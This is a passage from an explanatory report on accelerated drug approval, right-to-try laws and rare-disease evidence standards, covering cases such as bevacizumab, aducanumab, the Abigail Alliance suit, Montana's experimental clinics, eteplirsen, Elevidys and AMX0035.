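| Unresolved | 15% | 20% |

In the longer study, the median time was 3.1 years to full approval and 3.8 years to withdrawal. Of the 102 converted approvals, 34 were for treatments shown to lengthen survival. Only 35 of the confirmatory trials had reported on quality of life, and 14 of those found an improvement. The results look better on a European scale that combines a treatment's effects, side effects and impact on quality of life, with 47% of the confirmatory trials showing a high benefit and 23% a low one.

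Drugs that lengthened survival also received full approval sooner, after a median of 2.2 years compared with 3.7 years for the others. Patients therefore have some reason to be sceptical of a drug whose benefit is still unconfirmed after four or five years.

Cancer drugs may make accelerated approval look worse than it is overall. Vokinger, Kesselheim and colleagues found in *Therapeutic Value of Drugs Granted Accelerated Approval or Conditional Marketing Authorization* (2022) that 39% of accelerated approvals had high added therapeutic value, and the share was higher outside cancer. Abolishing accelerated approval would not end the use of surrogate endpoints. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* describes a 2026 study in JAMA, which found that most approvals of adult cancer drugs over the past two decades were regular approvals for additional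 uses, based on surrogate endpoints. Those approvals do not carry the requirement to confirm the benefit that accelerated approval does.

### Years of life gained

One very good drug can outweigh many useless ones, so counting successes and failures does not show whether accelerated approval was worthwhile. In *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the total gain. They studied 90 cancer approvals granted between 2012 and 2020 and estimated how many Medicare patients took each drug before the FDA converted or withdrew its approval, or before the end of 2020. They applied survival results from clinical trials to those patients to estimate the years of life gained by the end of 2022.

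About 179,000 patients got early access, and together they gained about 76,000 years of life. Some 81,000 of them took drugs that trials later showed to lengthen survival, while 86,000 took drugs that did not. It is unknown whether the drugs the remaining patients took lengthen survival.

Patients gained an average of about five months each, but few gained close to that amount. The 21,695 people treated for melanoma gained about 19 months each, while the 31,245 treated for breast cancer gained about 19 days each. Three approvals, one for melanoma and two for lung cancer, accounted for 68% of the years gained.

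Accelerated approval had poor results in breast cancer partly because the FDA dealt with the good drugs faster than the bad ones. Three of the six breast cancer approvals were for drugs that lengthened survival, but their early-access periods averaged 16 months, against 36 months for the others. Most early users were therefore taking drugs that did not help them live longer. Accelerated approval also adds less benefit when a good drug's confirmatory trial is quick, because the drug would soon have reached patients anyway.

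The gain for the whole country was probably larger than 76,000 years, because Medicare patients account for only a little over half of American cancer diagnoses and some of them were still alive when the count stopped. But Naci and colleagues counted some survival gains that could be due to chance and did not subtract harm from side effects. An industry-sponsored study estimated the national gain at 263,000 years, but it left out 47% of the eligible approvals.

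Early access cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 for each year of life gained. American analysts usually consider $100,000 to $150,000 good value. The melanoma drugs cost about $26,000 per year gained, and the breast cancer drugs $4.5 million.

The best case for early access to HIV drugs is indinavir, which received accelerated approval in March 1996. Almost a year later, researchers stopped a trial of 1,156 patients early because the drug was working so well. Over about nine months, 3.1% of those on two older drugs died, compared with 1.4% of those who also took indinavir. At that rate, giving indinavir to 10,000 similar patients while the trial was running would have prevented about 170 deaths. The American death rate from HIV fell by 47% between 1996 and 1997, but accelerated approval was only partly responsible, because ritonavir, which had not needed it, was also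 on sale by then, although many patients found it hard to tolerate.

### Bevacizumab and the women who wanted to keep it

In February 2008 the FDA gave accelerated approval to bevacizumab (Avastin), made by Genentech, for breast cancer that had spread. The agency's advisers had voted five to four against approval. In the main trial, women who took the drug with chemotherapy typically went more than eleven months before their cancer grew, compared with about six months on chemotherapy alone, but they did not clearly live longer. The drug could also cause serious bleeding, heart failure and holes in the gut.

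In two further trials, bevacizumab delayed the cancer's progression by only about one to three months and again did not clearly improve survival. In December 2010 the FDA proposed to withdraw the drug's approval for breast cancer. Genentech demanded a public hearing, and in June 2011 women with advanced breast cancer testified that the drug was keeping them alive. Genentech asked the FDA to keep the approval while the company ran another trial and looked for a way to identify the women who benefited most.

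The National Breast Cancer Coalition, a network of patient organisations, took the FDA's side. It had long argued that a new drug should help women live longer or better, not just slow a tumour on a scan. All six advisers at the hearing voted against Genentech, and the commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, withdrew the approval in November 2011.

Some of the women who testified may have been right about their own cases. But a woman who had lived for three years on bevacizumab could not know how long she would have lived without it, and women who had died on the drug could not testify. Genentech later ran the trial it had proposed, and the results supported the coalition's position more than the company's. Bevacizumab delayed the cancer's progression by about two months, and the blood marker did not identify the best candidates for the drug, as the company had hoped it would.

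After the FDA withdrew bevacizumab's approval for breast cancer, doctors could still prescribe it for the disease because it remained on sale for other cancers, and Medicare went on paying for it. But women with less generous insurance faced a bill of about $88,000 a year.

### Aducanumab and the Alzheimer's Association

The main Alzheimer's patient group campaigned for the approval of aducanumab, which Biogen designed to clear amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with the disease. Biogen stopped two large, identical trials in March 2019 because they seemed bound to fail. After analysing more data, it announced that patients on the high dose in one trial had declined 22% more slowly than those on a placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. The other trial still showed no benefit. About four in ten patients on the high dose had swelling or small bleeds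 in the brain, mostly without symptoms.

In November 2020 the FDA asked its advisers whether the positive trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten said no and one was uncertain. The Alzheimer's Association, a large charity partly funded by drug companies, including Biogen, still pressed for approval. Patients had not had a new kind of Alzheimer's drug since 2003, and those in the early stages could become too ill to benefit while Biogen ran another trial.

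The FDA granted aducanumab accelerated approval in June 2021 because the drug reduced amyloid. The agency had not asked its advisers about approving the drug on that basis, and three of them resigned. It gave Biogen until 2030 to report a confirmatory trial. Biogen set a price of $56,000 a year, which the Alzheimer's Association called "simply unacceptable", and later halved the price.

In April 2022 Medicare decided to pay for amyloid drugs with accelerated approval only when patients took them in a clinical trial. The Alzheimer's Association also campaigned against this decision. Few patients took aducanumab, and in January 2024 Biogen announced that it would abandon the drug to concentrate on other Alzheimer's treatments. It also abandoned the drug's unfinished trial, so whether aducanumab worked will probably never be known.

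The association can point to lecanemab, another drug that removes amyloid, which slowed decline by 27% in a trial of about 1,800 people. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in January 2023 and full approval that July. The trial result makes it more plausible that aducanumab helped some people slightly. But lecanemab's benefit was still small, at 0.45 points on the same scale, and its makers had finished the trial before the accelerated approval, so patients did not have to wait until 2030 for an answer.

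### Why the promise is hard to enforce

Gonsalves described how a company has less reason to finish its trials once it is selling the drug, and pricing adds to this problem. Naci and colleagues point out that the prices of cancer drugs do not rise after a trial confirms that they extend life, so the company gains little if the trial succeeds and could lose the product if it fails. Recruiting patients also gets harder once doctors can prescribe the drug, as Fauci had feared would happen under the parallel track.

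Even a completed confirmatory trial may not settle the question. *Spending by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* examined 38 drugs that received accelerated approval between 2012 and 2017. For 23 of them, every confirmatory trial used only surrogates as its main outcome. Once the FDA converts such a drug to full approval, it has much less power to demand a better trial. Cliff told the American Association for Cancer Research, in its *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024), that the agency then "relinquishes significant leverage".

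If a drug's confirmatory trial fails, the FDA has to take the drug away from patients who believe in it. Those patients are easy to identify, and some of them are doing well. The harm from keeping an ineffective drug on sale is harder to see, because it consists of side effects, wasted money and better treatments not taken. This gives officials a reason to delay, and the company can use every step of the procedure to delay further. Makena, a drug for preventing premature birth, stayed on the market until April 2023, four years after its confirmatory trial failed.

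The most practical remedy is to have the trial well under way before sales begin, as the Treatment Action Group proposed for saquinavir in 1994 and as Congress allowed the FDA to require in 2022. Naci and colleagues also suggest that Medicare pay less for a drug until the company proves its benefit. Patients Rising, an advocacy organisation, objects to Medicare second-guessing the FDA. MacKay Jimeson of Patients Rising told Managed Healthcare Executive that Congress had made accelerated approval "a legitimate form of approval", and that Medicare was trying to save money without listening to patients. Jimeson has a point, since early approval does little for a patient who cannot afford the drug. But a lower price would be less drastic than Medicare's refusal to cover aducanumab outside trials, and it would give companies a reason to produce that evidence.

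### Speed without weaker evidence

In June 2025 the FDA announced the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher programme. The agency promised to cut review times from 10–12 months to one or two, and left the standards of evidence unchanged. A product could qualify by, for example, meeting a large unmet medical need, being affordable or being made in the United States.

The FDA has awarded vouchers to 22 drugs and approved 12 of them, several at least eight months sooner than usual, according to *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026). They include a pill for lowering cholesterol and the first gene therapy for a genetic form of hearing loss. The gene therapy also received accelerated approval, so a company can get both a faster review and an earlier endpoint.

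Critics worried that the government was favouring companies that had met President Trump's demands, such as lowering prices. The FDA has awarded no vouchers since Makary, who launched the pilot, left in May 2026. In November Reuters reported that the agency had shelved the pilot, although the health department insists it is continuing. Career scientists again control the timetable for the nine drugs still in the pilot.

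At best, a voucher could save a patient less than a year. Tibau and colleagues estimate that accelerated approval saves about three years for important drugs. It saves more time because companies spend far longer running trials than the FDA spends reviewing the results. Patient groups that want much faster access therefore usually ask the FDA to accept less evidence, or ask for the drug before it is approved.

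## Right-to-try laws and the claim to take one's own risks

AIDS activists argued with the FDA about which drugs looked promising and how to test them, whereas the right-to-try campaign is mainly about who decides whether a dying patient may take an unapproved drug. In *Patients Have a Right To Try. Why Can’t They Use It?*, Singer (2026) complains that regulators consider how much risk they will tolerate on patients' behalf rather than how much the patients would accept.

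### The argument and its premises

A competent adult may refuse treatment even if refusing means death, and may accept an approved treatment that could be fatal, such as harsh chemotherapy. A dying patient should therefore be free to take an unapproved drug if its maker will supply it.

Few people dispute a patient's right to refuse treatment, but that right does not obviously include a right to buy a drug. The philosopher Jessica Flanigan argues in *Pharmaceutical Freedom* that the two go together. Doctors respect refusals because patients know best what their own lives are worth to them, and Flanigan thinks this applies equally to a patient who wants a drug. But a purchase, unlike a refusal, involves a seller. Governments have long restricted what companies may sell, even to willing buyers, partly because the seller usually knows more about the product.

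The premise about dangerous approved drugs can also be challenged, because researchers have already measured what those drugs do. A patient who risks death from chemotherapy can find out roughly how likely it is to bring remission. Campaigners can fairly reply that doctors may prescribe an approved drug for a disease it has never helped. American law therefore already lets patients gamble on whether a drug works, as women with breast cancer could with bevacizumab. But thousands of people may have already taken an approved drug, whereas only a few dozen may have taken one that has just finished Phase 1.

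It is also unclear how well anyone can consent to a drug when nobody knows whether it works. It must be possible, since volunteers in Phase 2 trials do it all the time. A doctor can at least describe how similar drugs have fared. By the FDA's rough figures, only 8 to 10% of drugs that pass Phase 1 pass both later phases. A patient who hears that and still wants the drug has knowingly accepted low odds. But in a trial, an ethics board checks what volunteers are told, and researchers can stop if the drug is hurting people. Outside a trial, a desperate patient may hear mostly from people who believe in the drug. That is a reason to regulate how companies and doctors obtain consent, but it does not show that dying people cannot give it.

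The argument is weakest where the patient's choice affects other patients. Suppose a trial needs 300 people and recruits 25 a month, so enrolment takes a year. If a fifth of the likely volunteers get the drug elsewhere, enrolment takes 15 months. If the drug works, everyone else with the disease waits three months longer for it, and some may die in that time. One remedy is to supply the drug only to patients who cannot join a trial, as the parallel track did.

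The first two premises do not require the patient to be dying, since healthy people may also refuse treatment. Dying patients are a special case because they have less to lose and cannot wait, but deciding that involves weighing risk and benefit, which is the FDA's job. Campaigners can either accept some official weighing of risks or extend the right to everyone, as they have chosen to do in Montana.

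### The Abigail Alliance case

Abigail Burroughs, a student at the University of Virginia, died of cancer in 2001, aged 21. Her oncologist had wanted to try two experimental drugs, but the companies developing them would not supply them. Her father founded the Abigail Alliance for Better Access to Developmental Drugs, which sued the FDA in 2003 together with the Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group. They wanted companies to be free to sell drugs that had passed Phase 1 trials to terminally ill patients with no approved options left. The FDA had not refused Burroughs the drugs, but the plaintiffs hoped that companies would be more willing to supply drugs they could sell.

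A district court rejected the claim in 2004. In May 2006 a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington revived it by two votes to one. Judge Judith Rogers, writing for the panel, found that the constitutional protection of life and liberty covered these patients' access to such drugs. She pointed out that for most of American history the government had not required proof that drugs worked, and that the common law had long recognised a right of self-preservation. The panel left the FDA's policy in place and sent the case back for the lower court to decide whether the agency had a strong enough reason for it.

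The full D.C. Circuit reversed the 2006 decision in August 2007, by eight votes to two, in *Abigail Alliance for Better Access to Developmental Drugs v. von Eschenbach* (2007). Thomas Griffith, who had dissented in 2006, wrote the majority opinion. He found that a right to experimental drugs was not "deeply rooted in this Nation's history and tradition", which is the test for rights the Constitution does not list. He reasoned that proof of efficacy might be a modern requirement, but governments had regulated the safety of drugs for much longer, and Phase 1 trials did not establish that a drug was safe. The FDA therefore needed only a rational reason for its policy, and protecting patients from potentially unsafe drugs met that standard.

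The judges disagreed mostly about how to describe the right. SCOTUSblog reported that the majority considered a narrow claim to experimental drugs, while the dissenters saw "a right to save one's life". The narrow claim was easy to reject, since there could be no tradition of a right to new drugs, but the broad one made it hard to see where the right would stop. Users of laetrile, a worthless cancer remedy made from apricot stones, also thought they were saving their lives, and in a 1979 case about it the Supreme Court had refused to exempt dying patients from the drug laws.

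The Alliance compared its claim to self-defence, since the law lets people use deadly force to survive an attack. Griffith answered that self-defence covers only what is reasonably necessary, and nobody could say that an unproven drug was necessary to save a life. This reply is fair, but it gives little comfort to a patient for whom the drug, though unlikely to work, is the only chance of survival. The losing side also exaggerated how much was known about safety. In *Court Denies Terminally Ill Patients Access to Experimental Drugs* (2007), the Washington Legal Foundation described drugs that had passed Phase 1 as already established to be "safe to use". The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2008, which left the matter to legislatures.

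### The Goldwater Institute's campaign

The Goldwater Institute, a libertarian think tank in Arizona, promoted a model right-to-try bill in the states. Colorado passed the first such law in 2014. By the time Congress acted four years later, 40 states had passed right-to-try laws, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Right to Try* (2018), though Goldwater counts 41. The state laws could not lift the federal ban on distributing unapproved drugs, so they did more to build support than to supply medicine. The research service notes that Goldwater also had the broader aim of ending the government's role in the individual's choice.

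In the summer of 2017 the Senate passed a right-to-try bill from Ron Johnson, a Wisconsin Republican, by unanimous consent. President Trump called for such a law in the next State of the Union address. In March 2018 the House passed a version with stronger protections for patients, but in May it accepted the Senate's version, which Trump signed on 30 May. The Act is named after three people with ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement, and a boy with Duchenne muscular dystrophy.

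These patients and their families were the public face of the campaign, but most established patient groups that took a position opposed it. In February 2018 the American Cancer Society's lobbying arm and nearly 40 other patient organisations warned that the House bills "would likely do more harm than good" (ACS CAN, *Proposed Right to Try Legislation “Would Likely Do More Harm Than Good”*, 2018). After the House improved its bill in March, 83 patient and provider organisations still opposed it. NORD's *Patient and Provider Orgs Oppose Right to Try* (2018) reproduces the May letter against the Senate version, which about 100 organisations signed. The signatories included the breast cancer charity Susan G. Komen, the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation, dozens of small rare-disease foundations and the Treatment Action Group, which had asked the FDA to slow down on saquinavir in 1994.

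The letter argued that the bill would not increase access, because refusals often came from drug companies, while the FDA approved more than 99% of the requests it received. The agency also sometimes improved the proposed dose or safety measures, and the bill would remove that check. The letter also objected that the Senate version set no standards for informed consent and would let companies treat patients for up to a year without telling the FDA. Public Citizen, a consumer group that also opposed the House bill, called it "false hope" legislation.

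### Two routes to an unapproved drug

Under expanded access, the doctor gets a letter of authorisation from the manufacturer, then applies to the FDA and to an ethics board. In an emergency the FDA can agree by telephone, and the doctor notifies the board afterwards. Under the 2018 Act, the doctor needs only the manufacturer's agreement and the patient's written consent.

| | Expanded access for one patient | Federal right to try |
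|---|---|---|
| Patient | Serious or immediately life-threatening disease; no comparable treatment | Life-threatening disease; has exhausted approved treatments; cannot join a trial of the drug |
| Drug | Any unapproved drug, even one with no human trials behind it | Must have completed Phase 1 and still be in active development |
| FDA permission | Required | Not required |
| Ethics board | Required, after the event in emergencies | Not required |
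| Manufacturer's consent | Required | Required |
| Price | Limited to certain costs | Limited to certain costs |

Expanded access also requires that supplying the drug not interfere with its development, a condition included in the Reagan-Udall Foundation's guide for applicants (2026). The Act instead protects trials by excluding patients who could join one. It also generally bars the FDA from holding a right-to-try patient's bad outcome against the drug, unless the information is critical to judging the drug's safety.

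Neither route requires a manufacturer to supply anything. Even Singer, who supported the Act, thinks companies should be free to refuse. The "right" therefore protects patients against FDA interference, but does little for a patient whose main obstacle is the company.

### How many patients used the Act

Companies must tell the FDA each year how many patients they treated and how many doses they supplied, but the agency publishes only the number of drugs. The FDA's *Right to Try Annual Reporting Summary* shows 12 drugs for the period from May 2018 to the end of 2022, four for 2023 and five for 2024, the latest year available. The total is at most 21, since the same drug may appear in more than one period. The FDA did not use patients' outcomes in its review of any of them.

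Trump has repeatedly said that the Act saved thousands of lives. The fact-checking site FactCheck.org asked the White House for evidence and received none (*No Evidence for Trump's Right to Try Claim*, 2026). The Goldwater Institute told the site that it could not track use of the law because of patient privacy. The FDA's table does not rule out a large number of patients, since one drug could in principle reach many. However, researchers who study access to experimental drugs know of only a handful of cases.

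Expanded access is used much more often than right to try. In the fiscal years 2019 to 2023, the FDA approved 17,806 of 17,964 requests for single patients, or 99%, and turned down about 32 a year. It approved about 3,600 requests a year in that period, up from about 1,200 a year between 2010 and 2015. Some of the rise probably came from the pandemic, when doctors sought experimental treatments for COVID-19. Singer credits right to try with part of it, arguing that the publicity made patients aware that they could ask for unapproved drugs and pushed the FDA to simplify its form, which now takes about 45 minutes. That is plausible, since the FDA introduced the shorter form in 2016, during the campaign for state right-to-try laws.

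The 99% approval rate is a little misleading, because a request reaches the FDA only after a company has agreed to supply the drug. The rate shows that the agency rarely refuses these requests, but not how many patients fail to find a willing company.

### Why companies say no

A company that wants to sell a drug nationally needs the FDA's approval, so it gains little by going around the agency. The FDA may also know about side effects from other companies' confidential data. Johnson & Johnson and Pfizer have both said they want its oversight when they supply drugs outside trials. Doctors seem to share this preference. In a survey of 238 community oncologists cited by FactCheck.org, 46% had tried to use expanded access, which requires FDA authorization, and 14% had tried to use right-to-try laws.

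Small companies have more to fear from bad publicity. *Why You Can't Use Your Right to Try*, an essay by someone paid to bring experimental treatments to Montana, explains that a biotech firm without a product on the market survives by raising money for one stage of testing at a time, so one bad headline could scare off the next investor. The 2018 Act shields companies from most lawsuits, but not from losing investors. They can charge only for certain costs, which exclude much of the time that lawyers and managers spend on a request. The author, who has an interest in changing the law but also talks to these companies for a living, considers investors a bigger obstacle than the FDA.

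Both sides of the 2018 debate now largely accept that the opponents were right about access. Their warnings about harm remain untested because so few people have used the law. Singer concludes that the law did not go far enough, and would replace the FDA's veto with independent organisations that rate drugs and leave the decision to patients. Companies could then sell drugs early without fear of the regulator, but they might never finish their trials, as Gonsalves warned about early approval. The organisations would then have little evidence for their ratings.

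### Treatments made for one patient

Goldwater's newer campaign concerns drugs that doctors design for one person's genes. Such a drug cannot complete an ordinary Phase 1 trial, so it does not qualify under the 2018 Act. Arizona passed the first law covering these treatments in April 2022. Oklahoma became the 18th state to do so in May 2026, according to Goldwater Institute's *Oklahoma Signs Right to Try 2.0 Into Law* (2026). In June Senator Johnson introduced a federal version, which went to the Senate health committee. It too would be voluntary for everyone involved.

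The case for different rules is stronger here than it was in 2018, because nobody can run a conventional trial of a drug with one possible user. Goldwater's best-known example fits this argument less well, because other children could use the same therapy. Lopez (2026), in *Statement on the Right to Try for Individualized Treatments*, told Kentucky legislators about Keira Riley, a baby with metachromatic leukodystrophy, a rare genetic brain disease, whose family had to go abroad for treatment. Her case illustrates the harm that delay can do, but the FDA approved a gene therapy for the disease in 2024, after researchers had tested it in 37 children. The FDA can also act quickly on a unique treatment. In 2025 it took about a week to authorise, through expanded access, a gene-editing therapy that doctors in Philadelphia had designed for a single baby.

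### Montana's clinics

Montana has extended the right to try furthest. Its 2015 law covered only terminally ill patients, but in 2023 large majorities in both chambers voted to remove that limit. A nonprofit that campaigns for longer lifespans had helped find people to draft the bill. Aging is not legally a disease, so people who hoped to slow it needed a law that did not require patients to have one.

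A second law, in 2025, created licensed clinics for experimental treatments. Niklas Anzinger, an entrepreneur who wants to speed up the search for life-extending drugs, worked on it with several biotech companies. This law was much more contentious than the first. The state House rejected the bill once before lawmakers revived it and passed it by a single vote, according to The Electric's *Morals in medicine* (2025).

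The final rules took effect on 25 July 2026. A treatment must normally have passed Phase 1 or have equivalent evidence of safety, and a review board must approve how the clinic will use it. The Montana Department of Public Health and Human Services' *Notice of Adoption* (2026) requires each board to have at least five members, including a Montana doctor, an ethicist and a researcher who understands clinical data. Clinics must report serious side effects to the state within five days, and boards must publish a summary of safety and treatment outcomes at least once a year. These protections go beyond the federal Act, which requires no review board.

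The first board includes three well-known researchers on aging, and Flanigan is its ethicist. A company linked to Anzinger's business group, Infinita, runs the board and charges drug makers $12,500 per application. MIT Technology Review's *Montana’s plan to become an experimental medical hub just pushed forward* reports that members receive a flat fee and that Anzinger promises not to influence them. The rules forbid members to have a financial interest in the clinics they oversee. But the company also wants the scheme to grow, and a board that rejected most drugs would soon have few paying applicants.

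Montana lets companies set their own prices, which addresses the complaint that they have nothing to gain. By early September the board had approved its first drug, according to MATR's *First experimental drug approved under Montana’s new, controversial right-to-try law* (2026), and Anzinger expected at least ten applications in the next year. The first clinics were likely to open around the end of 2026.

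Most of the early interest has come from companies working on cancer and diseases of the nervous system, not on aging. One of the first applicants, WinSanTor, is testing a drug for painful nerve damage in Phase 2 trials. Its chief executive, Stanley Kim, hears from patients whose pain has made them suicidal, and plans to sell them the drug at cost while the trials continue. Kim also hopes that data from Montana will speed up approval, but without a comparison group, the data will provide little evidence of whether the drug works. The sales could also draw volunteers away from the trials, because Montana's law, unlike the federal Act, is not limited to people who cannot join a trial.

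Other companies are holding back. Thomas Joudinaud, who runs the French firm Ceres Brain Therapeutics, thinks the scheme suits its drug but fears that an accident in Montana would damage the company's standing with the FDA. Supporters have asked the agency to promise that it won't penalise companies for taking part, but it has only restated the federal Act. Even if the agency made that promise, it might not keep it under the next president. For now, the FDA's power over the national market gives companies a strong reason to finish their trials and keeps many of them out of Montana.

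## Rare-disease groups and flexible standards of evidence

The rare-disease foundations that opposed the federal Right to Try Act mostly want approved drugs that insurers will pay for. Since few of their diseases have enough patients for an ordinary trial, they ask the FDA to be flexible about what it accepts as proof.

### Too few patients for an ordinary trial

American law treats a disease as rare if it affects fewer than 200,000 people in the country, and many rare diseases affect only a few hundred. Kyle Diamantas, then acting FDA commissioner, wrote in FDA's *Delivering Answers and Hope for Rare Disease Families* (2026) that nearly 95% of rare-disease patients have no approved treatment. Advocates usually apply that figure to diseases rather than patients. The share of patients without one is probably lower, since companies tend to work on the more common rare diseases first.

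Suppose a drug has a moderate effect, half as large as the typical variation between patients (half a standard deviation). A trial needs about 64 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If 300 Americans have the disease and a third are at the right stage for the trial, at most 100 could enroll, fewer than the 128 needed. Detecting an effect three times as large would take only eight or nine people per group. Small trials can therefore detect very large benefits but usually miss modest ones.

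Patients also decline at different rates. One boy with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease, may stop walking at nine and another at 13, so in a trial of a dozen boys chance can make an ineffective drug look effective. Many patients are children, who cannot consent for themselves, and American research rules limit the risks a child may run without a prospect of benefit. A child who takes a placebo for a year may permanently lose the ability to walk or swallow in that time. In *Lessons Learned from our Roundtable with Rare Disease Advocates* (2026), FDA leaders accept that small numbers of patients and rapid decline often make large trials infeasible.

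Researchers can avoid placebos by using an external control group of people with the disease who were followed without being given the drug. Everyone in the trial then gets the drug, but the two groups may differ in ways unrelated to it.

### Families who organised the research

In the 1970s companies had little reason to develop drugs for rare diseases, which had few customers. Abbey Meyers began campaigning after a company dropped an experimental drug that was helping her son, who had Tourette syndrome. She and other parents lobbied for the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, and their coalition became the National Organization for Rare Disorders (NORD). The Act gave a company seven years of exclusive sales for a rare-disease drug and a tax credit for half the cost of its human trials, which Congress later cut to a quarter. It made these drugs more profitable but did not change the standard of proof.

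Families then began to organise the science themselves. The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation kept a national patient registry and put about $150 million into a company's search for drugs. That search led to ivacaftor, which treats the underlying defect in some patients and won approval in 2012. Pat Furlong, who had two sons with Duchenne, founded Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy in 1994. In 2014 the group gave proposed guidance on Duchenne drugs to the FDA, which published its own draft the next year.

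Registries give patient organisations unusual influence. A company that has no placebo group needs records of untreated patients, and often only a disease foundation has them. For Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited brain disorder, the nonprofit CHDI Foundation runs the main source, Enroll-HD, a study of more than 20,000 people.

### Eteplirsen and twelve boys

Boys with Duchenne make almost no dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle. Eteplirsen, from Sarepta Therapeutics, helps cells skip a faulty stretch of the gene and make a shortened version of the protein. It suits about 13% of patients.

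Sarepta's main trial had 12 boys. Eight took the drug and four took a placebo for 24 weeks, then all 12 took the drug. The company compared them with untreated boys from Italian and Belgian registries and calculated that after three years the treated boys could walk 151 metres further in six minutes. FDA reviewers did not trust the comparison. How far a boy walks depends partly on how hard he tries, and boys in a trial that their families believe in may try harder.

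The dystrophin results were less open to that objection, but the increase was tiny. In 12 boys from another trial, the average level rose from 0.16% of normal to 0.44% after 48 weeks, still well within the range for typical Duchenne, which is below about 3%.

Parents campaigned hard for approval of eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. According to BioSpace's *How HIV/AIDS Activism Led to Broader Patient Activism in Clinical Trials* (2019), 109 members of Congress urged the FDA to speed up approval of a Duchenne drug, 36 Duchenne experts wrote in support of eteplirsen, and 52 members of the public spoke at a 12-hour advisory meeting in April 2016. The advisers still voted seven to six that the dystrophin results were not good enough for accelerated approval.

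Janet Woodcock, the head of the FDA's drug centre, overruled her staff. Ellis Unger, a senior reviewer, appealed, calling eteplirsen a "scientifically elegant placebo". The commissioner, Robert Califf, also had doubts but deferred to Woodcock, and the FDA granted accelerated approval in September 2016. BioSpace reported that many observers thought Woodcock was also worried about Sarepta's finances, because a refusal might have ended the company's other work on Duchenne. If so, the agency was partly judging the value of future drugs, which the legal test for approving eteplirsen did not cover.

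The parents had a reasonable argument about timing. Eteplirsen had few serious side effects, and muscle that a boy loses while waiting for a better trial does not come back. But the FDA wanted a final report on that trial by May 2021, and Sarepta missed the date by years. In November 2025 the company announced the results of a placebo-controlled trial of two similar drugs, which the FDA had also approved on small rises in dystrophin. The drugs did not clearly help boys climb stairs faster, the trial's main measure. Sarepta blamed the result on disruption from COVID-19.

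### Elevidys and the deaths from liver failure

Sarepta's next Duchenne product, Elevidys, is a gene therapy priced at $3.2 million. A single infusion of a modified virus carries a shortened dystrophin gene into the muscles. In June 2023 Peter Marks, then head of the FDA's biologics centre, overruled reviewers and granted it accelerated approval for boys aged four and five. That October a placebo-controlled trial of 125 boys missed its main goal. After a year the treated boys had gained 2.6 points on a 34-point scale of movement and the boys on placebo had gained 1.9, a difference that could be due to chance.

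Some secondary measures, such as how fast a boy could get up from the floor, looked better. Marks relied on them in June 2024 when he overruled his staff again and extended approval to patients aged four and over, including those who could no longer walk. The 125-boy trial had not included any patients who could no longer walk. These patients are usually older and heavier, so they receive more of the virus.

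Two teenagers who could no longer walk died of acute liver failure after taking Sarepta's gene therapy Elevidys, one in March 2025 and the other in June. A 51-year-old man then died in a trial of another Sarepta gene therapy that used the same kind of virus. On 18 July the FDA asked Sarepta to stop all shipments of Elevidys. The company refused, then agreed three days later. Within about a week the agency let shipments resume for boys who could walk. In November 2025 it removed the approval for everyone else and added its strongest type of warning, citing liver damage.

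Families disagreed about the halt. Some, whose sons were waiting for an infusion or might soon stop walking and no longer qualify, pleaded with the FDA to lift it. Others wanted to know why Sarepta had not told them sooner about the death in its other trial. Unlike eteplirsen, which a boy can stop taking, Elevidys is irreversible. It also leaves antibodies that may rule out a better gene therapy later, so a family that accepts weak evidence may be risking more than side effects.

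### AMX0035 and a promise to withdraw

ALS usually kills within two to five years of the first symptoms. In 2014 millions of people poured ice water over their heads to raise money for research, and the ALS Association put about $2.2 million of the proceeds into AMX0035, a combination of two compounds that a small company, Amylyx, had developed.

The first trial had a standard design, with random assignment and a placebo, but it had only 137 participants and lasted 24 weeks. People on the drug declined by 1.24 points a month on a 48-point scale of daily function, compared with 1.66 points for those on the placebo. The difference narrowly passed the usual statistical test. The FDA at first wanted a second trial, and ALS groups gathered more than 50,000 signatures asking it to act on the results of the first.

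In March 2022 the FDA's advisers voted six to four that the evidence was not enough. In September the agency called them back, which it rarely does. An FDA official asked what Amylyx would do if its larger trial, already under way, failed. Justin Klee, the company's co-chief executive, promised to withdraw the drug. This time the advisers voted seven to two in favour, and the FDA approved the drug that month.

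The larger trial had 664 participants and lasted 48 weeks. In March 2024 Amylyx announced that AMX0035 had not slowed the disease, and in April it took the drug off the market in the United States and Canada. Sales in 2023 were about $381 million.

Of these three cases, AMX0035 best supports flexible standards, even though the drug failed. Patients waited about 18 months for a clear answer, and in the meantime they took a drug whose side effects were mostly stomach trouble. The answer came that soon because Amylyx had started the larger trial before approval, and the drug came off the market because the company kept its word. The FDA had granted regular rather than accelerated approval, which did not depend on that trial, so a less scrupulous company could have fought to keep selling the drug.

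### The Promising Pathway Act

Many ALS advocates wanted Congress to go further. The Promising Pathway Act, which the Republican senator Mike Braun introduced in several versions in the early 2020s, would have created a provisional approval for drugs against serious diseases. A company would still need substantial evidence that its drug was safe, but only early evidence that it worked. Approval would last two years, with renewals up to a total of six, and patients taking the drug would join a registry. Supporters thought this was a reasonable trade-off for people who would die before a normal trial ended.

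NORD opposed the bill, arguing that existing law allowed the FDA to be flexible and that patients would end up with drugs that nobody had shown to work. Other opponents doubted that the registry could show whether a drug worked. It would have had no comparison group, and some people with ALS live for a year after diagnosis while others live for ten. The case of AMX0035 supports the opponents, since the drug had better evidence than the bill would have required and still failed.

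The bill had one advantage over accelerated approval in that permission to sell would have expired automatically. But after six years a company could have earned a good deal from a useless drug, and patients who believed in the drug would have pressed Congress for an extension. The bill had not passed when Braun left the Senate in January 2025.

ALS groups had more success with a less ambitious law. ACT for ALS, which President Biden signed in December 2021, authorised up to $100 million a year for five years, partly to fund experimental drugs for people who could not join a trial. Researchers collect data from these patients while the trial continues. This resembles the AIDS activists' parallel track, but with public funding because companies say they cannot afford to provide the drugs this way.

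### Baby KJ and treatments for one patient

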